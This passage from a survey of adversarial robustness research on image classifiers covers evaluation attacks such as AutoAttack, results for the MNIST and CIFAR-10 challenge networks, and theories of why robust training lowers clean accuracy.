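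Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack aims at each wrong class in turn. They proved that this always finds the worst case for linear models, but they have no such proof for deep networks. In 2019, the attack took first place on both leaderboards, reducing accuracy to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10.

The choice of starting points also matters. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) measures how much a robust CIFAR-10 network's outputs differ between starting points in the ball. The average distance was 0.38 for random starting points and 6.41 for starting points found by taking two steps that pushed the outputs in a random direction. This weakens the evidence from the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran, because starting points that are far apart as images can produce nearly identical outputs.

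With the same amount of computation, the new starting points lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 challenge network from 46.06% to 44.45%. A tuned version of the attack lowered it to 44.00% with 3,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 180,000 for MultiTargeted. On MNIST, the new starting points barely lowered accuracy, from 90.31% to 90.21%, and the tuned version needed a million gradient computations per image to lower it to 88.13%.

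### AutoAttack

By 2020, the worst-case accuracy reported for a new defence depended heavily on which attack its inventors chose and how well they tuned it. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test with nothing to tune, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail.

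Two of the four are versions of PGD with an adaptive step size. The step size starts at 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball. The attack then checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. On CIFAR-10, the step size can shrink from 16 to 1, on the 0–255 scale, by step 70. The large early steps explore the ball widely, and the smaller later steps refine what the attack has found.

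The two versions of PGD use different losses. One keeps cross-entropy, whose gradient depends on the scale of the network's raw scores, or logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, but it pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Something similar happened with a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues (2019), whose accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and still 79.67% under adaptive PGD with cross-entropy.

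For the other version, Croce and Hein designed a loss that ignores the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ are the three largest logits in order, then

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃).

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the correct class has the 5, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one, so a higher loss is more closely tied to misclassification than with cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Atzmon network's accuracy under this targeted attack was 41.16%.

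The loss made more difference than the step size. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and the adaptive version reduced it to 54.00%. Switching the adaptive version to DLR brought the average down to 48.53%. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concludes that no single loss, including DLR, is reliable everywhere, and gets better results by changing the loss partway through a run. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best single loss reduced accuracy to 46.62%, and the best combination reduced it to 44.50%.

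The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits inside the ball. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It is included to find adversarial examples when unreliable gradients make the other three attacks fail.

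Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, most of them for CIFAR-10 or MNIST. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. Several defences that had reported higher accuracy than PGD training did much worse than PGD training under AutoAttack. Reported accuracy could be too high even when the original attack was long. *ME-Net* (2019), which combined adversarial training with randomized image reconstruction, reported 52.8% on CIFAR-10 after attacks of 1,000 steps. A version of AutoAttack adapted to randomness reduced accuracy to 26.3% on a subset of 1,000 test images.

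AutoAttack, too, gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Xiao and colleagues (2020) built a CIFAR-10 network whose output jumps as the image changes, which makes its gradients nearly useless. They reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and AutoAttack as a whole reduced it to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice the queries and ten restarts, the network classified only 8.0% of a 500-image sample correctly. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and an attacker who studies a particular defence may still do better.

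RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, made AutoAttack its standard test. The leaderboard excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimization loop when they classify an image, because such features mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Its maintainers also accept results from attacks designed for a particular network, and want the best known estimate of each network's worst-case accuracy, whichever attack produced it.

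### The original networks under the new attacks

The table shows the accuracy of the two challenge networks under attack on all 10,000 test images, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracies differ slightly from those in the 2017 paper, so the networks probably come from separate training runs of the same recipe. The fairest baselines are therefore the best PGD results that Mądry and colleagues posted when they opened the leaderboards.

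| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| PGD at the opening of the leaderboard | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| Adaptive PGD, DLR, nine targets | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| FAB, nine targets | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 88.50% | 44.04% |

On MNIST, the lowest accuracy on the leaderboard is 88.00%, from an attack that Siyuan Yi submitted in August 2021, eight months before the challenge closed. Nearly four years of competition lowered the opening score by 1.62 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the leading entry stood at 44.71% in August 2018 and at 44.03% after MultiTargeted. *Diversity can be Transferred* reports 44.00%, which is 3.04 points below the opening score.

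These corrections are small compared with the collapse of other defences. The CIFAR-10 result looks especially solid. The results of MultiTargeted, AutoAttack and the attack with diverse starting points differ by only four images in 10,000, and gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack do worse than gradient-based ones. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports another gradient-free attack that left 47.16% accuracy with at most 5,000 queries per image, while the best gradient-based attack at the time had lowered it to 44.71%. The network's worst-case accuracy is probably not far below 44%, though agreement between attacks cannot prove it.

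In the MNIST column, by contrast, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy more than all three gradient-based attacks. This is one of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues describe, but it is mild here, since the gap between Square Attack and adaptive PGD is about 200 images. Gowal and colleagues closed the gap by running ordinary PGD with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each, which lowered accuracy to 88.21%. That took 1.8 million gradient computations per image, whereas Square Attack reached 88.56% with 5,000 queries.

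### Thresholds in the MNIST network

The weights of the MNIST network suggest why its gradients are a poor guide. Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer, which has 32 filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. After PGD training, the network used only three of them, and each of the three had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter no longer compares neighbouring pixels. It takes one pixel value x and outputs

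ReLU(αx − β),

where α and β are constants. The output is zero until x passes the threshold β/α and then rises in a straight line. The rest of the network therefore receives three copies of the digit, each cut off at a different brightness.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. At radius 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, and the filter still outputs zero. A white pixel can fall from 1 to 0.7, which lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.2 but leaves the stroke visible. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so the filter removes most of the perturbation before it reaches the second layer. The simplified network that told a 7 from a 1 failed because hundreds of tiny changes added up, but here the filter reduces the changes to the background to zero.

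The zero gradient is accurate for a black pixel, because no allowed change has any effect, but misleading for a grey pixel at 0.4, because raising it by 0.3 takes it well past the threshold. PGD misses this unless a random start happens to land on the other side of the threshold, while Square Attack tests large changes directly. This would also explain why restarts help PGD so much on MNIST. In the first entries on the leaderboard, PGD with 100 steps left 92.52% accuracy with one start and 89.62% with 50.

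Other layers also changed. The second layer had few large weights, and the output layer relied heavily on class biases, which are constants added to each class's score. Two networks trained from different random weights ended up with similar biases. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that the network learns to predict them less readily.

Thresholding alone did not reproduce the result. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without PGD training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding the pixels protects a network with standard training about as well as PGD training does. The results differ possibly because rounding turns both 0.7 and 1 into 1, whereas a ReLU filter preserves the difference, so changes to the strokes still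 reach the later layers. Either way, the filters depend on MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels.

### Perturbations measured in another norm

A threshold protects against many small pixel changes but not against a few large ones, and an attacker limited by the ℓ2 norm can make either. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a budget of 2.25 is enough to change all 784 pixels by 0.08 each or to turn five pixels from black to white.

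Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is less robust in the ℓ2 norm than their PGD tests suggested. They described its accuracy as quite good even at radius 4.5, where the perturbations could confuse a person. *Diversity can be Transferred* applies an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the network's prediction. On the MNIST challenge network, the average size of this change was 2.25. At most half of the images can therefore require 4.5 or more, so worst-case accuracy at that radius is at most about 50%, and probably far lower. The thresholds may well have made PGD less effective here too, since the gradient at a black pixel doesn't show that turning it white would change the prediction.

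On CIFAR-10 the smallest change had an average ℓ2 size of 0.67, compared with 1.74 for a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255. Athalye and colleagues also caution that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection under other measures. The figures of 88% and 44% therefore apply only to ℓ∞ perturbations within the radius tested.

### Proving the worst case

An attack limits worst-case accuracy from above. To limit it from below, someone has to prove for each image that no perturbation in the ball changes the answer. A quick way is to compute the range that every unit can take over the whole ball and carry these ranges forward to the output. Suppose a network's score for the correct label, relative to its rival, is

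s = 1.5 − ReLU(δ) − ReLU(−δ),

with δ between −1 and 1. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so the range method guarantees only that s is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This proves nothing, since the label is safe only if s stays above zero. But the two terms can never both be large. An exact method treats δ ≥ 0 and δ ≤ 0 as separate cases. In each case the formula is a straight line with a minimum of 0.5, so the label is safe throughout the ball.

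The same approach works in principle for any ReLU network, because the network is linear once each unit is fixed as on or off. Checking every case gives the exact worst case for that image, regardless of how good any attack is. However, the number of cases can double with every unit whose state the perturbation can change. Exact proofs are therefore practical mainly for small networks on simple data such as MNIST, and most proofs for larger networks use valid but looser bounds.

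Croce and Hein's tests include one MNIST network with a proof of this looser kind, which Zhang and colleagues (2020) had trained to make proofs possible. At radius 0.3, at least 93.32% of the test images are provably safe, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures, which differ by 64 images. The original report gave 96.38%, so AutoAttack removed at least 79% of the overstatement. The network's guaranteed accuracy is more than four points above the original PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy is nearly the same (98.38% against 98.53%). However, its training kept the bounds tight, so attack and proof may not agree as closely for networks trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10 at large radii, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet match the accuracy that PGD training shows under attack.

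## 2018 to 2020: explanations of the lost clean accuracy

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight points. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried to explain this kind of loss. They disagreed on whether the data make it unavoidable under any training method or whether it comes from how networks learn from a limited number of images.

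### Clean accuracy by radius and training-set size

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks with PGD at several radii and attacked each one at its own training radius. The last column shows how a network with standard training performed under the same attacks.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy after PGD training | Under attack, PGD training | Under attack, standard training |
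|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 (standard training) | 99.31% | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | 29.45% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.99% | 92.86% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 0 (standard training) | 92.20% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell with every increase in the radius, by 12.6 points in total. On MNIST, it barely changed for radii up to 0.2, then dropped by 1.6 points at 0.3.

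Clean accuracy might fall because a network in PGD training never sees a clean image. Tsipras and colleagues therefore also trained on batches that were half clean and half perturbed. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.56%, so it mostly traded one kind of accuracy for the other. At 0.3 on MNIST, clean accuracy rose to 99.17%, close to that of standard training, while accuracy under attack fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Most of the loss on MNIST therefore seems to come from training only on perturbed images, but this explains the loss on CIFAR-10 less well.

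The effect of PGD training on clean accuracy also depended on the number of training images. With few images, PGD training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and beyond a certain size PGD training gave lower clean accuracy than standard training. Tsipras and colleagues compare the benefit on small training sets to that of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. When examples are scarce, a network gains from learning that small pixel changes don't affect the label. The same effect may have caused the fall in clean error that Goodfellow and colleagues saw on MNIST in 2014, but it doesn't explain why PGD training does worse than standard training on larger training sets.

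### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which the loss persists however much data there is. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the reliable feature x₁ alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.8% of the time. To get the highest clean accuracy, a classifier should rely mainly on the weak features.

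An attacker with a radius of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. This moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the averaging classifier is wrong more than 99.8% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of x₁, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than the averaging classifier's.

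Perhaps a cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both scores. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then worst-case accuracy at any radius of 2η or more is at most

δ × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, this is 19 times the clean error.

The proof depends on inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart. Suppose the reliable feature x₁ is +1 but the weak features follow the pattern of class −1. The input could be an unaltered example of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of that class, or an attacked example of class +1 whose reliable feature is right, which happens for 95% of that class. If the classifier outputs "+1" on a fraction q of these inputs, it is wrong on 0.05q of the clean examples of class −1 and right on 0.95q of the attacked examples of class +1. Accuracy under attack on class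 +1 therefore rises by 19 points for each point of added clean error on class −1.

The trade is far worse when x₁ and the weak features all point to −1. Answering "+1" there is wrong for 95% of the clean examples of class −1 and right for only 5% of the attacked examples of class +1. The same holds with the classes swapped, so no mixture of answers can gain more than 19 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost.

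A classifier with 1% clean error can thus have a worst-case accuracy of at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 4% clean error and to 95% at 5%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches the 95% limit. More training data doesn't raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues also analysed training a linear classifier on this task, with a standard loss and slightly stronger weak features. They proved that minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% worst-case accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, which makes both accuracies equal p. The weights are zero because a weak feature helps by η on average, but the attacker can take away at least 2η, so giving it any weight does more harm than good.

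These theorems are about artificial data, but Tsipras and colleagues also checked them on real images by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that had little correlation with the label, whereas adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was still robust. Adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its accuracy under attack, as in the artificial task. The experiment covered only two classes and a linear model, and a single pixel is a much more natural feature in a centred digit than in a photograph.

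### A network trained on features that people don't see

For photographs, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, designed a more direct test. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if E[y f(x)] is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if

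E[ minimum over δ of y f(x + δ) ]

is still positive, where δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its agreement with the label. The weak features of the artificial task are an example.

To test whether CIFAR-10 contains such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features help predict the label. For each training image, they chose a target class at random, perturbed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it accordingly. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered very slightly and labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled.

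A new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images, compared with 95.3% for training on the original images and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images was almost unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

In a harder version, every image of a given class had the same target label. If all dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify the dogs in the test set as cats. Accuracy on the original test set was still 43.7%.

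In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated images until the last internal layer of a PGD-trained network responded to them much as it did to the original training images. The new images kept mainly the features that this network used. A second network, trained on them in the standard way without any attack, had good accuracy on clean images and moderate accuracy under attack.

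Goh found that in the random-target version of the relabelling experiment, a network could get a small amount of accuracy from robust features that the perturbations had slightly altered, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. This explanation fits the fixed-target version less well, since robust features there point to the wrong answer. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples have another cause. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) credit others who replicated and extended the experiments with refining the account.

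If standard networks use features that an attacker can reverse, PGD training has to discourage their use, which may lower clean accuracy. The 63.3% accuracy came from a network that had to rely on non-robust features, so it doesn't show how many more test images a network would misclassify without them. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial dataset with non-robust features on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Robust training finds this classifier, while standard training does not. The existence of non-robust features therefore doesn't by itself make a loss of clean accuracy unavoidable.

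### Clean errors and errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the error count instead of the features. If some perturbation in the ball makes the network misclassify an image, either the network was already wrong on the clean image, or it was right and the perturbation carried the image across the decision boundary. No image falls into both groups, so

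worst-case error = clean error + boundary error,

where boundary error is the share of images that the network labels correctly but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to move them across. This is bookkeeping, and it holds for every classifier and every dataset.

With standard training, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 91.7% under the 20-step attack. With PGD training, clean error was 12.7% and boundary error was 41.5%. PGD training is meant to reduce only the sum of the two, so a rise in clean error helps whenever it brings a larger fall in boundary error. Here boundary error fell by over six points for each point that clean error rose.

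The size of the trade-off between clean and worst-case accuracy depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but its worst-case error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean error and 50% worst-case error.

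Boundary error can't be used directly as a training objective because it jumps when an image crosses the boundary and has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smoother upper bound. Suppose a two-class network computes a score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign. A perturbed image x′ lies on the other side of the boundary only if f(x) f(x′) is zero or negative. If φ is a decreasing loss that is at least 1 at zero, then φ(f(x) f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 whenever the prediction changes, for any positive constant λ. Its maximum over the ball, averaged over images, is therefore at least as large as the boundary error.

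For several classes, this leads to the method they call TRADES, which minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × maximum over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

Here L is the cross-entropy loss and f(x) is the list of class probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, whether or not those outputs are correct. PGD training has a single term, which compares the output on the perturbed image with the true label. TRADES also uses PGD to find x′, but the search must start from a slightly altered copy of the clean image, because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself.

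The weight 1/λ controls how much clean accuracy the network loses. Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized residual network on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031 and a small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.1. They attacked both with PGD, using 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
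| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, the more the weight increased, the less accuracy under attack was gained for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 18.2 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added 6.0 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. In the last step, from 3 to 5, clean accuracy fell about twice as much as accuracy under attack rose. On MNIST, at this small radius, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights.

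PGD training loses more clean accuracy than its level of robustness requires, at least as measured by 20-step PGD. With a wide residual network and a weight of 1 on its robustness term, TRADES reached 88.64% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.14% under this attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for PGD training. Raising the weight to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.92% and raised accuracy under attack to 56.61%.

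In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, but left misclassified images unperturbed. They then identified the training images that the network classified correctly but that a perturbation within a tenth of the usual radius could push across the decision boundary. Weakening the perturbations on these images to that tenth, or removing them, hardly affected accuracy under attack, and an appropriate choice of perturbation raised clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images seriously reduced accuracy under attack. The network therefore seems to learn little robustness from full-strength perturbations of images that are already close to the boundary. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between changes in the image and changes in the network's internal representation, but the experiment doesn't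 test this interpretation.

### Distances between the classes

Yang and colleagues argued that a classifier can be robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without losing clean accuracy. Their theorem requires that any two possible images from different classes be at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance.

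An image moved by at most r is still within r of its own class. Every other class was at least 2r from the original image, so it is at least r from the moved one. The correct class therefore stays the closest, except for a possible tie when the image moves by exactly r, and the classifier is right on every clean image and throughout the ball of radius r around it.

On both datasets, differently labelled training images are far enough apart that balls of the usual radius around them do not overlap. Test images were slightly farther from differently labelled training images, at least 0.812 away on MNIST and 0.220 on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They objected that Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task does not meet the condition of Yang and colleagues' theorem, because its classes overlap. They argued from their measurements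 that separated classes are the realistic assumption.

The theorem is sound, but it assumes a classifier defined using every possible image of every class, information that a network has to learn. Suppose a photograph of a frog is 0.30 away from the nearest frog in the training set and 0.25 away from the nearest truck. The ideal classifier labels it correctly because the photograph is one of the possible frog images used to define it. A classifier that goes by the nearest training image would label it a truck, even though no frog and truck in the dataset are closer than 0.212.

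Gaps between a finite number of images also don't show that the classes themselves are separated. In the artificial task with 10,000 weak features, two examples with different labels differ on each feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest of these differences, which is above 5 for nearly all pairs. Among 60,000 examples there are about 900 million pairs with different labels, and even the closest would be roughly 4 apart, while the attack radius is 0.06. The examples would therefore pass the separation test by a wide margin, although it is a theorem that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the distribution they come from. This doesn't show that CIFAR-10 has the same conflict between accuracy and robustness, because pixels in photographs are not independent noise, but the distances between its images can't rule it out.

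There is evidence that the gap between MNIST classes is smaller than the gap between the dataset's images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues changed each pixel of a set of digits by at most 0.3, and most human judges agreed on a new label for about a quarter of the altered digits. If these altered digits count as possible members of the new class, the classes come within 0.3 of each other, and the theorem no longer applies at the usual MNIST radius.

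Yang and colleagues' training results give more evidence about the cause of the loss on CIFAR-10. Their PGD-trained network labelled 99.84% of clean training images correctly, but only 83.51% of clean test images. The gap was much smaller for standard training, which scored 100% on training images and 93.81% on test images. Under a ten-step attack, the PGD-trained network scored about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. It could evidently be accurate and fairly robust on its training images, but it failed to carry this over to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the PGD-trained network's clean test accuracy to 85.20% and changed its accuracy under attack little.

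Yang and colleagues also measured how fast a network's outputs change inside the ball, because their ideal classifier's outputs change slowly. On CIFAR-10, standard training scored 426, PGD training scored 26, and TRADES with a weight of 6 scored 13. Slow change is only part of what makes a network robust, however. A method that directly penalises large input gradients scored 29, close to PGD training, but was only 80.74% accurate on clean images and 21.32% under attack.

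On MNIST at radius 0.1, PGD training caused hardly any loss of clean accuracy. A small network reached 99.31% with PGD training and 99.20% with standard training, while a larger one reached 99.48% with PGD training and 99.51% with standard training.

### A cost that comes from limited data

If every perturbed image is labeled correctly, PGD training gives the network more correct information than standard training, yet the network can make more errors on clean test images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how this gap between training and test accuracy can arise even when a perfect predictor exists and the labels contain no noise.

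Their simplest example has three input features and a target that is an exact weighted sum of them, with true weights (4, 0, 1). The training set has one example, x = (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 1). Adding a second correct example, x = (1, 1, 0) with target 4, changes the learned weights to (2, 2, 1). The second example fixes the sum of the first two weights at 4 but does not determine how that sum is divided, and an equal split gives the smallest sum of squares.

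Before the extra example, the weights were wrong by 4 in the first place and correct in the other two. Afterwards they are wrong by 2 in each of the first two places. Whether that is better depends on how much each feature varies in new data. If the average square of the first feature is 1 and that of the second is 10, and the features are uncorrelated, the average squared error on new examples is

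- without the extra example: 1 × 4² = 16
- with the extra example: 1 × 2² + 10 × 2² = 44

Adding a piece of correct, noiseless information almost tripled the error. This happens because the learner's bias toward small weights spreads a correction into a direction where mistakes add a lot to the error.

A theorem gives the general rule for linear regression. Let v be the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly reveal, w the part that remains unknown, and Σ a matrix describing how the features vary and correlate. The extra examples lower the clean error by

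vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The left-hand term measures what the learner gains and is never negative. The right-hand term measures the harm in directions that the data still do not determine, and it can be negative. In the example, v is (2, 2, 0) and w is (2, −2, 0), so the gain is 44, the harm is 72, and the error rises by 28. There is no harm if the examples together cover every direction, which makes w zero, or if all features vary equally and independently.

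Adversarial training adds examples in a similar way, and a large network can fit them all in many ways. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a smooth curve fitted to points on a staircase. A straight line through a few points captures the overall slope. Forcing the curve to be flat around each point makes it follow the individual steps, but it can then be far off between and beyond the points. With enough points, the curve can no longer be far off.

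The theorem applies to neural networks only by analogy, but it suggests a prediction that Raghunathan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on labelled sets of different sizes and found that the difference in clean error between PGD training and standard training shrank as the set grew. This is consistent with limited data causing the lost accuracy, and using unlabelled images was one way to reduce that loss. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and it stresses the amount of training data.

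### Would the loss disappear with unlimited data?

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions. Tsipras and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the classes nearly indistinguishable, while Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that perturbations never change the correct answer and that a perfect predictor exists. The disagreement is about which of these assumptions describe photographs, and it has a measurable consequence. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited data, while on the other two accounts a good enough training method would eventually remove it.

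Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training went from helping to hurting clean accuracy as the training set grew, while Raghunathan and colleagues found that the harm shrank. Both can be true over different ranges of training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and others from 2020, in which the loss of clean accuracy caused by a weak attacker first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to nothing. A strong attacker, whose perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, causes a loss that never goes away. By this definition, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is probably weak, while 0.3 on MNIST is at least partly strong, given the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Yet the loss is small on MNIST and large on CIFAR-10, so at these sample sizes something other than the attacker's strength must account for most of the difference. The training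 gap that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 suggests that limited data is a cause.

Raghunathan and colleagues also point out that human vision is both accurate and robust, since people don't notice small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people make more errors than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier could match a person and still be less accurate than a network with standard training. The human example shows that a classifier can be robust and highly accurate, but not that it can be robust without losing the last few points of clean accuracy.

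Even where classes meet, the unavoidable conflict between clean and worst-case accuracy may be mild. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies ℓ2-limited attacks on distributions in which the probability of a label can pass smoothly through one half, so that some inputs are ambiguous. It starts from a variant of the TRADES split that counts every input whose predicted label can change, including those the classifier gets wrong. It then derives how fast the worst-case error can approach the lowest possible clean error as the number of training examples increases. For a fixed attack radius, some distributions leave a gap between these two errors even for someone who knows the distribution completely.

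For certain shrinking radii, they proved that no method can achieve both the best rate on clean data and the best rate under attack. In one case, with a single input feature, n training examples and a radius of n^(−1/2), the extra worst-case error can shrink like n^(−3/8), but only like n^(−1/3) if the classifier must also keep the best clean rate. The ratio between the two grows like n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 at a million examples, ignoring constant factors. The theorem covers smooth, low-dimensional distributions and gives no figure for CIFAR-10. That dataset's 50,000 labelled training images are too few to show whether the loss of clean accuracy would shrink to zero with more data.

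## 2018 to 2026: gains from more data, larger networks and better training

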